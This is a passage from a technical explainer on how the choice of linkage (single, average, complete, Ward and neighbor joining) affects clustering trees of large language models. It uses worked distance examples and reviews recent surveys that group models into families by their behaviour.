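In the eight-model example, family X and the bridge come within 3.1 of family Y. The largest mixed set is the bridge and the model that scores 8, so m = 2. Each group contains three models within 3.1 of one another, so s = 3. With α = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the groups stay apart. The stray then joins family Y at 4, and everything joins at 4.1. The two-group cut is the same as under average, complete and Ward linkage. With α = 2, the groups merge at 3.1 and the chaining returns. The matrix doesn't determine the right α, so the user has to choose it.

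The modification also makes single linkage unstable. Martínez-Pérez gives an example with two groups of four models, in which models in the same group are 1 apart and one link connects the groups. All eight models join at a height of 1 if that link is also 1 long, but if it is very slightly longer, SL(1) keeps the groups apart until just above 2. A second version, SL*(α), also separates large groups connected through small ones, but it can be unstable even when the distances are almost ultrametric, a special case in which single, complete and average linkage and SL(α) are all stable.

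Martínez-Pérez (2013) proves in *Gromov-Hausdorff Stability of Linkage-Based Hierarchical Clustering Methods* that, apart from some exotic cases, adding any rule of this kind to single linkage makes it unstable.

Carlsson and Mémoli later took a different approach, tracking groups across several parameters so that density counts as well as distance. The result is harder to present than a dendrogram. *Cotorsion torsion triples and the representation theory of filtered hierarchical clustering* (2019), which also combines distance and density, notes that there is no clear way to visualise such output.

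### One overestimated distance under complete linkage

Complete linkage doesn't chain, because two groups can join at a low height only if all their members are close. But one large distance can keep two otherwise similar groups apart. *ENTROPY2VEC* (Irawan, Diandaru and colleagues, 2025) uses a density-based method to build a tree of human languages, partly to avoid single linkage's chaining and complete linkage's sensitivity to outliers.

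Changing one distance in the seven-model matrix can change which models complete linkage groups together. Suppose the e–g entry, which set the height at which complete linkage joined ef with g, rises from 5.7 to 7.0 and the other 20 distances stay the same. The distance between ef and g is now 7.0, so complete linkage joins cd with ef at 6.4 instead. Model g joins them at 10.1, and the two-group cut changes from abcd and efg to ab and cdefg. Developer Y's models, c and d, move from developer X's group to developer Z's, although the changed entry involves neither of them.

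The same change has no effect on single linkage, which uses the distance of 3.7 between f and g. Under average linkage, it raises the height at which g joins cdef from 6.95 to 7.28, but the groups stay the same. The next table shows that errors in this entry can still affect average linkage. The table leaves out Ward linkage because the altered distances may not be Euclidean.

| Linkage | Two groups in the original matrix | The groups change if the e–g entry, originally 5.7, |
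|---|---|---|
| Single | abcdef and g | falls below 3.4 |
| Average | ab and cdefg | falls below 5.3 or rises above 8.9 |
| Complete | abcd and efg | rises above 6.4 |

Single linkage can produce the wrong groups when an entry is too low, complete linkage when one is too high, and average linkage in either case. In this matrix, if the entry is too high, it takes a larger error to change the groups under average linkage than under complete linkage, but lowering the entry by just over 0.4 is enough to change the average-linkage groups.

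The altered matrix breaks the triangle inequality. The distance from e to g is 7.0, but the distance through f is only 2.0 + 3.7 = 5.7. No three models on a scale could have these distances, but some common measures of dissimilarity can also violate the inequality. Suppose model f's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with both e's and g's, while e's and g's scores are uncorrelated. If distance is one minus correlation, f is 0.29 from both e and g, but e and g are 1 apart.

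A distance defined as one minus the share of matching answers always satisfies the triangle inequality if all models answer the same questions, because wherever e and g differ, f must differ from at least one of them. The distances can violate the inequality if different pairs are compared on different questions, for example because some answers were invalid.

### A comparison on tokens

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested three linkages on real data in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*. They clustered tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, rather than models. For each of six models, they sorted the vocabulary into 16,000 groups of tokens with similar internal representations. They then added up the probabilities the model gave to tokens in the same group, so that "TV" and "television"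 could count as one answer, and used the totals to estimate how likely the model's answer was to be wrong.

The next table gives the results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows the results for a version of the method without these token groups.

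| Model | Single | Average | Complete | No token groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.652 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.746 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.722 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.697 | 0.796 | 0.798 | 0.754 |

Single linkage scored about 0.10 to 0.12 lower than average linkage for Llama 3 and the three Qwen models. For those four models, its groups were worse than having no groups. It scored slightly lower than average linkage for Llama 2 and about the same for Mistral. Average and complete linkage gave almost identical results throughout, and the pattern was similar on two other sets of questions.

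Chaining is a likely explanation, because a long chain of tokens would pool the probabilities of unrelated words. The differences between models fit this explanation. Llama 2 and Mistral have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, so 16,000 groups average two tokens each. The other four have vocabularies of more than 128,000, so single linkage makes many more merges and has more chances to form chains. A typical tree of language models has far fewer items, and the researchers who build it rarely have an outside test like this one to show whether a linkage has produced bad groups.

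## Average linkage in two surveys of current models

Average linkage takes every pair of models into account, so one unusual pair usually has less effect than under single or complete linkage. Two surveys from the summer of 2026 used it to build trees of current models. Bruckner's census covered 165 models, and *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models from six families.

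The researchers also counted how often a model's nearest neighbour belongs to its own family. That count comes directly from the distance matrix, so it can help show whether a weak result is due to the distances or the tree.

### Why average linkage is the usual default

Average linkage keeps the scale of the original distances because the average height at which pairs of models join equals the average distance in the matrix. The seven models in the earlier example are 6.8 apart on average. Their average join height is also 6.8 under average linkage, compared with 3.1 under single linkage and 11.4 under complete linkage.

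Average linkage also tends to have the highest cophenetic correlation, as it did for the seven models. It has done well in simulations too, where researchers generate artificial data with known groups and check which methods recover them. According to *Characteristics of Methods for Clustering Observations*, in the manual for the statistics package SAS, either average or Ward linkage did best in most of these studies, and single linkage almost always did worst.

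Most of those studies used compact groups of roughly equal size or spread, which favours average and Ward linkage. According to SAS, average linkage is also somewhat biased towards groups of equal variance. Model families may not be so compact or uniform. Bruckner's families range from one model to 30, and Qiao and colleagues' GPT family runs from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.2.

Average linkage also depends on the exact sizes of the distances, not just their order. Suppose a group of two models could merge with model K, which is 0.10 and 0.50 from its members, or with model L, which is 0.28 and 0.30 from them. The means are 0.30 and 0.29, so average linkage chooses L. If we take the square root of every distance, the means become 0.51 and 0.54, so average linkage chooses K. Single and complete linkage make the same choice before and after, because taking roots doesn't change which distance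 is larger. Bruckner built the tree from average Jensen-Shannon divergences without taking roots, which could have affected the groups.

### Three results from Bruckner's census

Bruckner collected the answers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models. The ten tasks in four languages produced about 326,000 answers. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process and might have grouped together for that reason alone.

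The average-linkage tree has a cophenetic correlation of 0.886, which suggests a good fit to the distances. But when Bruckner cut it into 19 groups and compared them with the documented families, the adjusted Rand index was 0.023, barely above chance.

The nearest-neighbour result was much better. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, and this was correct for 59.5% of the 163 models with at least one relative in the census. The paper gives the chance rate as 18.4%, which is the score from always guessing Qwen, the largest family, with 30 of the 163 models. A neighbour picked at random would come from the right family about 9% of the time.

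The rate varied widely between families. The next table shows those with at least eight models.

| Family label | Models | Share assigned to the right family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30 | 73% |
| GPT | 21 | 90% |
| "Other" | 17 | 6% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% |
| GLM | 12 | 83% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 75% |

The "other" label covers models from unrelated companies, so there is no reason for them to resemble one another. Excluding them raises the overall rate to about 66%.

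### How a tree can fit well and still miss the families

An example with twelve invented models shows how all three results can hold at once. Four developers each built three models. Nine models are ordinary, and the other three, each from a different developer, are odd.

| Pair of models | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary models from the same developer | 0.1 |
| Two ordinary models from different developers | 0.2 |
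| Any pair that includes an odd model | 1.0 |

Each ordinary model's nearest neighbours come from its own developer. The odd models are equally far from every other model, so none has a single nearest neighbour. If we count them as failures, the nearest-neighbour method is right for nine of the twelve models (75%). The distances are ultrametric, so the average-linkage tree reproduces them exactly and has a cophenetic correlation of 1.

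A researcher who knows there are four developers might cut the tree into four groups. Three of the groups then contain one odd model each, and the fourth contains the nine ordinary models, which come from all four developers. The ARI between these groups and the developers is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

The families are still in the tree, below the cut. Cutting it into seven groups leaves the odd models on their own but sorts the ordinary ones by developer, which raises the ARI to 0.62. The cophenetic correlation is 1 for both cuts because it describes the whole tree, so a high correlation can't show that a particular cut is good.

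It can't show that the tree contains families either, because the largest differences in distance dominate the calculation. A tree that kept the three unusual models apart but joined all nine ordinary models at a single height would contain no families, yet its correlation would still be 0.998. Bruckner's 0.886 could also come mostly from the gap between ordinary and unusual models, with the families adding little.

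The outliers in this example are so far from the other models that all four linkages produce the same four groups. The choice of linkage matters when outliers are closer. Suppose models in one broad family are on average 0.5 from models in another, and the farthest pair across the two families is 0.8 apart. A stray model is between 0.6 and 0.7 from every member of both. Average linkage joins the families at 0.5 and leaves the stray separate. Complete linkage attaches the stray to one of the families first, because 0.7 is less than 0.8.

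Images of handwritten digits show the same tendency. In *Various Agglomerative Clustering on a 2D embedding of digits*, an example from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, average linkage produced a couple of groups with very few images. Single linkage was more extreme, putting most of the digits in one very large group.

### Two explanations for the low score

Bruckner attributes the ARI of 0.023 to the mixed "other" label, to families with only one model, and to the family signal being local, meaning that a model tends to be close to some of its relatives but whole families don't form compact groups.

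The family sizes allow a rough check of the first two reasons. The census has about 1,200 pairs of models with the same label, and only 136 of them are pairs of "other" models. If a cut misplaced all 17 "other" models but matched the labels of all the rest, the ARI would still be about 0.8 or higher. Single-model families matter even less, because only two models have no relative in the census. The labels alone therefore can't explain a score near zero. Scattered families might explain it, if close relatives form many small clusters in different parts of the tree.

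Another possible explanation is that average linkage put unusual models in most of the 19 groups and nearly all the others in one large group. In the most extreme case, 18 models would each be alone in a group and the remaining 147 would share one. With Bruckner's family sizes, the ARI would then be between about −0.02 and 0.05, whichever 18 models were alone. The reported ARI of 0.023 is within that range, but several large groups that each mixed families could score just as low.

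The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly right. Bruckner released the raw data and code, so other researchers could test both explanations. The simplest test is to list the sizes of the 19 groups. If most contain only one or two models, researchers could remove those models and cut the tree again. A much higher ARI would mean that outliers were hiding the families, while another score near zero would support Bruckner's view that the families are scattered. Running complete and Ward linkage on the same matrix would show how much the result depends on average linkage.

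### Evidence from later work

No one appears to have published such a rerun. *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a page for a tool that checks which model a provider is serving, uses Bruckner's released answers as a reference but doesn't cluster them.

Separate data support the nearest-neighbour result. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Of the 93 models that had a relative in the survey, 56 (60%) had a relative as their nearest neighbour, almost the same rate as Bruckner's. Parikh measured similarity differently, counting only shared answers that were not the most common ones and giving rarer answers more weight.

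Parikh then replaced each answer with a random one that was about as common, which preserved how conventional or unusual each model tended to be. The nearest neighbour was still a relative for about 43 of the 93 models. Much of the resemblance between relatives therefore comes from being similarly conventional, though they also share particular rare answers. Part of Bruckner's 59.5% may have the same cause.

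*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tried to identify 94 models from their answers. With one answer to each of 40 questions, choosing the model with the smallest Jensen-Shannon distance was right 65% of the time, while a method based on the probability of each answer was right 92% of the time. Using Jensen-Shannon distance can therefore lose some information about a model's identity before anyone builds a tree, although Bruckner's larger samples should reduce this loss.

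Parikh also found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, the closely matched pair from Bruckner's census, were each other's closest match. Single, complete and average linkage all group two models that are each other's nearest neighbour in a distance matrix, so findings about such pairs depend less on the choice of linkage than findings about large branches do.

Outliers need more caution, because an unusual result may come from the company hosting a model. Bruckner found that two companies' versions of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart, well above the median of 0.463 for different models. Parikh tested 96 deployments of 13 open models and concluded that one offered as Llama 4 Maverick was really Gemma 4, which the provider denied. When the number of groups is fixed, a faulty or mislabelled deployment could take up one of them as easily as an unusual model could.

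### A survey based on full responses

Qiao and colleagues used longer answers. Each of their 32 models responded once to the same 10,000 prompts, which came from 13 public tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A separate model, called an encoder, turned each response into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. The distance between models m and m′ is the average distance between their encoded responses to the same prompt:

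D(m, m′) = (1/10,000) · Σ ‖E_m[i] − E_m′[i]‖,

where E_m[i] is model m's encoded response to prompt i.

The nearest neighbour came from the same family for 21 of the 32 models. With these family sizes, choosing neighbours at random would produce about five such matches. In the average-linkage tree, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 72B Instruct split off first, and several of the remaining groups contained models from more than one developer. This mixing was strongest among recent models.

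To test these results, the researchers encoded every response again with three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller than the original. The number of models whose nearest neighbour was from the same family stayed between 19 and 22, and the same two models were the outliers each time.

Changing the definition of distance had a larger effect. One alternative compressed the disagreements across prompts into a single score, which reduced the count to 17. Another compared the pattern of distances among each model's own responses, without matching the responses by prompt, and gave a count of 14. A fourth measure compared the individual tokens in each response instead of a summary of the whole response. It ranked the pairs of models in nearly the same order as the original distance, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

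The survey's second tree, based on the token measure, has the same two early outliers and the same mixing of recent models. Both trees use average linkage, so their agreement shows that the pattern holds under a different distance measure, but not whether it would hold under a different linkage, which the paper doesn't test.

### Findings from the matrix and findings from the tree

Another linkage could change only the two surveys' findings that need a tree as well as the distances. The next table separates these from the findings that come directly from the distances.

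| Finding | Survey | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours identify the family for 59.5% of models | Bruckner | Matrix |
| Palmyra X5 closely matches a Qwen3 model | Bruckner | Matrix |
| Nineteen groups match the families at an ARI of 0.023 | Bruckner | Tree and cut |
| 21 of 32 models have a nearest neighbour from the same family | Qiao and colleagues | Matrix |
| GPT-2 has the largest average distance to the other models | Qiao and colleagues | Matrix |
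| Distances between families are smaller for newer models | Qiao and colleagues | Matrix |
| GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 72B split off first | Qiao and colleagues | Tree |
| Recent models from different developers share branches | Qiao and colleagues | Tree |

A finding from the matrix can still be misleading. For example, GPT-2 is both the oldest model and the most distant from the others, so it contributes to the apparent trend towards smaller distances.

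In the matrix, several recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models have a nearest neighbour from another developer, which gives some support to the tree's mixing of recent models across developers. The linkage still affects which of these models share a branch and how high they join, so some recent models from different developers may behave alike even if the tree's particular groups are wrong.

The early split of the two outliers, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 72B, is probably more secure. The matrix shows both at large distances from the rest, and its distances can be used to check whether the split depends on the linkage. If each of the other 30 models is closer to all 29 of its companions than to either outlier, single, complete and average linkage would all group those 30 together, apart from the outliers.

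Even so, the position of Qwen2.5 72B may reflect this set of responses more than the model in general. The model was not extreme in Parikh's one-word census, which scored models by how unlikely their answers were given the other models' answers. It scored 1.98 bits, while the most unusual model, Phi-4, scored 5.30. One-word answers are a different test from full responses, so the two results don't contradict each other. The checks with other encoders can't rule out a problem with the deployment, because all the encoders processed the same responses.

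Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem in Bruckner's comparison because they don't cut their tree into a fixed number of families. If they had cut it into six groups to match the six families, and each outlier had formed its own group, only four groups would have been left for the other 30 models, which include members of all six families. The ARI could then have been no higher than about 0.70, even if the cut had split no family except by removing its outlier.

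Their paper also applies the four-model test for trees with branches of unequal length, which neighbor joining can draw. If the distances fit such a tree exactly, the two largest sums of distances are equal for any four models. Half the difference between these sums averaged 1.5% of the largest distance in the matrix, or about 1.7 units, but reached about 14 units in the worst case. The two closest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, are 6.8 units apart, so even when the average fit is good, some errors can be larger than the distances between close relatives.

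## Ward linkage, psychometric profiles and the effect of family size

Single, complete and average linkage compare groups only by the distances between their members. Ward linkage also considers the number of models in each group, so a developer that releases more models can change where other developers' models appear in the tree.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Sha, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used Ward linkage to compare nine models by their answers to seven psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires have 157 items and measure 20 traits, such as agreeableness, respect for authority and support for dominance over other groups. Each model answered every item five times in English and five times in Chinese. If a model refused, or replied that an item didn't apply to an AI, the researchers asked again, up to five times in all,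 before recording a non-answer. The share of non-answers ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2.

The tips of each tree are the nine models, not the languages or the traits. The researchers built one tree from the scores, one from the non-answers and one from both. They filled gaps with the average across models and rescaled the features so that all varied equally. They then calculated Euclidean distances, which makes Ward linkage valid.

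In the combined tree, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 formed the closest cluster, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were nearby, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 were farther away. The researchers concluded that the tree did not simply separate models from China-based developers from the rest. The two Claude models would merge first under any linkage, because the first merge always joins the closest pair. They were also the closest pair on two other distance measures.

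The rescaling makes rare non-answers count heavily. If only one of the nine models consistently fails to answer an item, that item adds 10.1 to that model's squared distance from every other model. Averaged over all pairs of models, any feature adds 2.25. This may help explain why DeepSeek and Kimi, which often gave no answer, were so far from the rest.

### Average linkage in a study of strategic reasoning

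*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) used average linkage because it is valid for non-Euclidean distances. The study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, auctions and bargaining. The models differed little in how well they coordinated but greatly in how often they cooperated, from 1.5% of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

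A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. But cooperation changed over time among models from the same developer. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

Affonso built the tree from the models' written reasoning, not their choices. He converted each of 41,520 passages into a list of 384 numbers that reflects its vocabulary, then averaged the lists for each model. The distance between two models is one minus the cosine of the angle between their averages. The tree's 34 tips include nine scripted strategies, such as "always cooperate", which went through the same process.

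The top join separates all the models from the scripts, which is unsurprising because a program generated the scripts' "reasoning" from their decision rules. Affonso also cut the tree into two, three, four and five groups. The scripts take up at least one group in each cut, so the models fall into at most four, too few to match the seven developers.

Lower in the tree, Anthropic's models form a tight group while OpenAI's are scattered. The distances themselves show the same contrast. Affonso measured it with a silhouette score,

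s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's mean distance to other models from its developer and b is its mean distance to models from other developers. A positive score means that a model is closer to its own developer's models. The average was 0.48 for Anthropic and −0.60 for OpenAI, and the overall score was 0.001. Without Anthropic, models from different developers were on average no farther apart than models from the same developer. Another linkage couldn't change these results, because they don't use the tree.

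Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training method produces a more consistent style, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause. The study's design may also have contributed. Four of the six Anthropic models were among the nine that played only against scripts, while the other 16 models also played against one another. Playing different opponents could have affected their word choice.

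### What a merge costs under Ward linkage

Under Ward linkage, the cost of a merge is the increase in total spread, the sum of squared distances to the group centres. Suppose that one group has n models and centre p, and the other has m models and centre q. The centre of the merged group is

c = (np + mq) / (n + m),

which is nearer to the centre of the larger group.

Measuring the first group from c instead of p adds n‖p − c‖² to its sum of squares. There is no other term, because the members' deviations from their own centre cancel out. The second group adds m‖q − c‖². The distance from p to c is m/(n+m) of the distance from p to q, and the distance from q to c is n/(n+m) of it. The total cost is therefore

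n · (m/(n+m))² · ‖p − q‖² + m · (n/(n+m))² · ‖p − q‖² = nm/(n+m) · ‖p − q‖².

Ward linkage multiplies the squared distance between two groups' centres by nm/(n+m), which is ½ for two single models, ⅔ for a single model and a pair, 1 for two pairs and 5 for two groups of ten. Bateni, Gowda and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering in Low Dimensions*, use the fact that this factor is always between half the smaller group's size and its full size. The factor therefore never exceeds 1 when a single model joins a family, however large the family is. When two families merge, it increases with the size of the smaller one.

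Under Ward linkage, family size affects even the nine-model psychometric tree. The six models from outside China are pairs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the three Chinese models each come from a different developer. At the same distance between centres, joining the Claude pair to a single Chinese model adds a third less to the within-cluster sum of squares than joining it to the GPT-5.4 pair, which would tend to mix the two origins. But joining two single Chinese models adds even less, which would tend to separate the origins, so the overall effect isn't clear. The distances alone give some support to the finding that origins mix, since some models from different origins were closer than some from the same origin.

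### How extra fine-tunes can change the upper branches

Suppose families A and B each contain n identical models. The distance between the families is 2, and a lone model, L, is at distance 3 from both. These distances are ultrametric, so single, complete and average linkage all join A and B at height 2 and add L at height 3, for any n. The distances are also Euclidean, because the three locations form a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 3.

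Ward linkage first merges the identical models in each family, which adds nothing to the within-cluster sum of squares. It then compares the increase from joining the families, n/2 × 4, with the increase from adding L to one of them, n/(n+1) × 9.

| Models in each family | Cost of joining A and B | Cost of adding L to one family | First merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | A and B |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | A and B |
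| 3 | 6 | 6.75 | A and B |
| 4 | 8 | 7.2 | L and one family |
| 10 | 20 | 8.18 | L and one family |

With four models in each family, L joins family A or B before the two families join each other, even though L is 1.5 times as far from each family as they are from each other. Ward linkage therefore fails to recover a valid cluster, the two families together. L is equally far from both families, so which one it joins depends on how the software breaks ties. Cutting the tree into two groups then shows L as a relative of one family and not the other.

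A single extra model can be enough to change the tree. With three models in each family, A and B still join first. If developer A then releases another copy of a model it already had, joining the two families raises the within-cluster sum of squares by 12/7 × 4, or about 6.86. Adding L to A raises it by 7.2, but adding L to B raises it by only 6.75, so the tree puts L in B's family even though they are unrelated.

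Real fine-tunes are not exact copies, but the same thing happens if the differences within each family are small enough. The effect becomes large in big collections. Bruckner's census had 30 Qwen models and 21 GPT models. If both families were very compact and a lone model were equally far from each, Ward linkage would join the families first only if the lone model were about 3.6 times as far from them as they are from each other. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) describes a related failure with three groups on a line, one four times as large as each of the others.

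A researcher can prevent this by giving each model a weight. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* notes that other weights can replace the group sizes in the update formula. If the copies in each family share a total weight of 1, the merge values return to 2 and 4.5, and A and B join first for any n. The researcher still has to decide which models count as copies, which is hard when the tree is meant to show how closely the models are related.

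### Where Ward linkage works well

In the four-model case, Ward linkage meets its criterion by choosing the division into two groups with the smallest total spread. Grouping L with one family gives a total spread of 7.2, while grouping A with B gives 8. Whether the smallest spread is the right goal depends on what the tree is for. A researcher who wants a few compact groups, each with a typical member near its centre, might reasonably choose it.

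Ward linkage also makes strays less likely to use up the groups in a cut. Under average linkage, a moderately unusual model can stay alone until late in the merging, which may be one reason Bruckner's 19 groups matched the families so poorly. Ward linkage can add such a model to a family with only a small increase in the within-group sum of squares, but the cut then doesn't show that the model was unusual.

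Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, prove that Ward linkage finds the grouping with the smallest total spread if the groups are far enough apart. The distance between any two centres must be at least 2 + 2√(2ν) times the largest radius, where ν is the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest's and a group's radius is the distance from its centre to its farthest member. This is about 4.8 radii for groups of equal size, and about 17.5 if the largest family has 30 models and the smallest has one.

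Ward linkage may also succeed when these conditions don't hold. However, Großwendt and colleagues show that without any separation, its total spread can exceed the smallest possible spread by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For points on a line, the factor stays below a fixed limit.

Simulations by Ferreira and Hitchcock (2009) also favour Ward linkage, which outperformed single, complete and average linkage, especially when groups were of similar size. *Shape Analysis of HII Regions* (2018), an astronomy paper, cites their comparison and uses Ward linkage to classify clouds of ionised gas.

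Ward linkage tends to produce groups with roughly equal numbers of members, as SAS notes. Comparisons on real data can therefore favour it when the known groups are equal in size. This was true of the groups that experts had identified in every dataset Mezzich and Solomon used for a 1980 comparison. Families of language models vary much more in size, so these results are weak evidence that Ward linkage would recover them.

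### What happens when distances are not Euclidean

The spread of a group also equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of its members, divided by its size. Software can therefore run Ward linkage from a distance matrix without locating any centres. It can do this for any matrix, including one that no arrangement of points could produce.

With one minus correlation as the distance, model f can be 0.3 from both e and g while e and g are 1 apart, much as in the earlier example of a broken triangle inequality. The squared distance from f to the centre of e and g would then be 0.3² − 1²/4 = −0.16. A squared distance can't be negative, so no such centre exists.

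*Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints* (Randriamihamison, Vialaneix and Neuvial, 2019) explains that Ward linkage still measures how varied a group is when the input is non-Euclidean, but the measure is no longer based on distances to a centre. *ClustGeo* (2017), a paper on clustering software, calls the usual criterion "meaningless" for such input unless researchers reinterpret it. The join heights still never decrease from one merge to the next, so the tree looks normal.

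The merges are less arbitrary than this suggests. Adding the same constant to every squared distance raises Ward's criterion for every merge by half that constant, so the order of merges stays the same. A large enough constant makes any distance matrix Euclidean. Randriamihamison and colleagues describe an equivalent result for similarities, which they credit to Miyamoto and colleagues. Ward linkage on a non-Euclidean matrix therefore gives the same groups as Ward linkage on a real set of points, but the distances between those points may be much larger than the original ones. For e, f and g, the constant has to be at least 0.21, more than twice the smaller squared distances of 0.09.

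### When a square root is enough

For several common measures, researchers can make the distances Euclidean by taking square roots. These measures already behave like squared distances.

| Measure | Why its square root is Euclidean |
|---|---|
| One minus cosine | It is half the squared distance between the two lists of numbers after scaling each to length 1 |
| One minus correlation | It is the same, after first subtracting each list's mean |
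| One minus the share of matching answers | It is half the average squared distance when each possible answer has its own column of zeros and ones |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | It equals a squared distance between points in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions |

*Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) sets out the link between the first two rows. It also covers Spearman correlation, since that is ordinary correlation applied to ranks. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) shows that one minus correlation can break the triangle inequality but its square root can't, a result that goes back to Gower in 1966. With the square root as the distance between e, f and g, the squared distance from f to the centre becomes 0.3 − 1/4 = 0.05, which is positive, as it should be.

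The last row is harder to prove. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) proves it for a wider class of divergences, and *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) credits the original result to Topsøe. The infinite number of dimensions is not a problem, because n points never need more than n − 1.

The square root of an average of divergences, such as Bruckner's, is also Euclidean if the average uses the same tasks and weights for every pair of models. Qiao and colleagues averaged ordinary distances instead. An average of Euclidean distances may not be Euclidean, but its square root is. As with the triangle inequality, the guarantee can fail if researchers compare different pairs of models on different questions.

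Affonso's reason for avoiding Ward linkage therefore applies to the untransformed cosine distances, but not to their square roots. Average linkage was a valid choice, but Ward linkage on the square roots would also have been valid.

### Two algorithms called Ward

The statistics language R offers two versions of Ward linkage, ward.D and ward.D2. Both use the same update formula, but ward.D2 squares the distances before each update and takes the square root afterwards, while ward.D uses the numbers as they are. According to *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, the two produce the same groups if ward.D receives squared distances and ward.D2 receives ordinary ones. If both receive ordinary distances, only ward.D2 follows Ward's criterion.

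When families A and B have three models each, and the distances are 2 and 3, ward.D2 joins A and B first because the height for that merge is 3.46, compared with 3.67 for adding L to either family. From the same matrix, ward.D calculates 6 for joining A and B but 4.5 for adding L, so L joins a family first. With ward.D, the two options tie when each family has two models, and L joins first when the families are larger. Under Ward's actual criterion, L joins first only when each family has at least four models.

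*Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* shows the same problem on 20 random points in four dimensions. The seven lowest join heights were the same for both versions, but the rest differed, and so did the trees. R's standard clustering function used to offer only the first version, under the name "ward", so older analyses that gave it ordinary distances did not use Ward's criterion.

The right version depends on the measure in the matrix:

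| Matrix contains | ward.D | ward.D2 or SciPy's Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Euclidean distances | Equivalent to Ward linkage on their square roots | Ward linkage |
| Squared Euclidean distances | Ward linkage | Squares them a second time |
| One minus correlation, one minus cosine or Jensen-Shannon divergence | Ward linkage on the Euclidean square roots | Squares them as if they were ordinary distances |

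Running ward.D2 on a matrix of one minus correlation therefore gives large differences more weight than running it on the square roots of those values, which are Euclidean distances. Running ward.D on the original matrix avoids this problem.

Using ward.D on ordinary distances is not always a mistake either. In 2005, Székely and Rizzo proposed a method that uses unsquared distances in this way, and argued that it suits a wider range of clustering problems. But this method gives less weight to large distances, and in the example above an unrelated model joins a family even sooner.

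## Trees that allow unequal rates of change: PhyloLM and LLM DNA

Single, complete, average and Ward linkage all draw trees in which every model is equally far from the root. As a record of ancestry, such a tree implies that all models have changed at the same rate. PhyloLM and LLM DNA, which both set out to trace ancestry, instead used neighbor joining, a method from biology that lets branches differ in length.

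### What equal branches imply about ancestry

Suppose an average-linkage tree joins two models at height 0.4. If the join represents a common ancestor, each model must have moved 0.2 away from it. The same applies to every join in an ultrametric tree, so models that share an ancestor must all be equally far from it, as if behaviour changed at a constant rate.

Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees*, describes how some taxonomists of the 1960s and 1970s used these trees to show only overall similarity, not ancestry. A 1970 tree of gulls, for example, summarised 51 skeletal measurements. Biologists later used the same algorithm, average linkage, to trace ancestry, on the condition that genes change at a roughly constant rate.

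That condition is hard to defend for language models. Living species have all had the same time to change since their common ancestor, but a model stops changing when its developer releases a fixed version. A base model from 2023 may have descendants with three more years of development, so its branch and theirs should differ in length even if behaviour changed at a constant rate per year.

Developers also put very different amounts of work into post-training, the stage in which they teach a base model to follow instructions, reason or refuse requests. In Bruckner's census, Nemotron was closer to Qwen models than to the Llama models it came from, while Cogito stayed close to its DeepSeek relatives.

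### Four models that every linkage misplaces

Suppose models B and D are heavily tuned descendants of base models A and C, respectively. The true families are AB and CD. A and C behave alike, perhaps because they were trained on similar text, but tuning has changed B and D in different ways.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| **B** | | 7 | 11 |
| **C** | | | 6 |

A and C are the closest pair, so every linkage merges them first. B and D are then equally far from the merged pair, and the software has to break the tie. These distances are Euclidean, so Ward linkage is valid too.

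| Linkage | A and C join | B or D joins them | The last model joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Complete | 3 | 7 | 11 |
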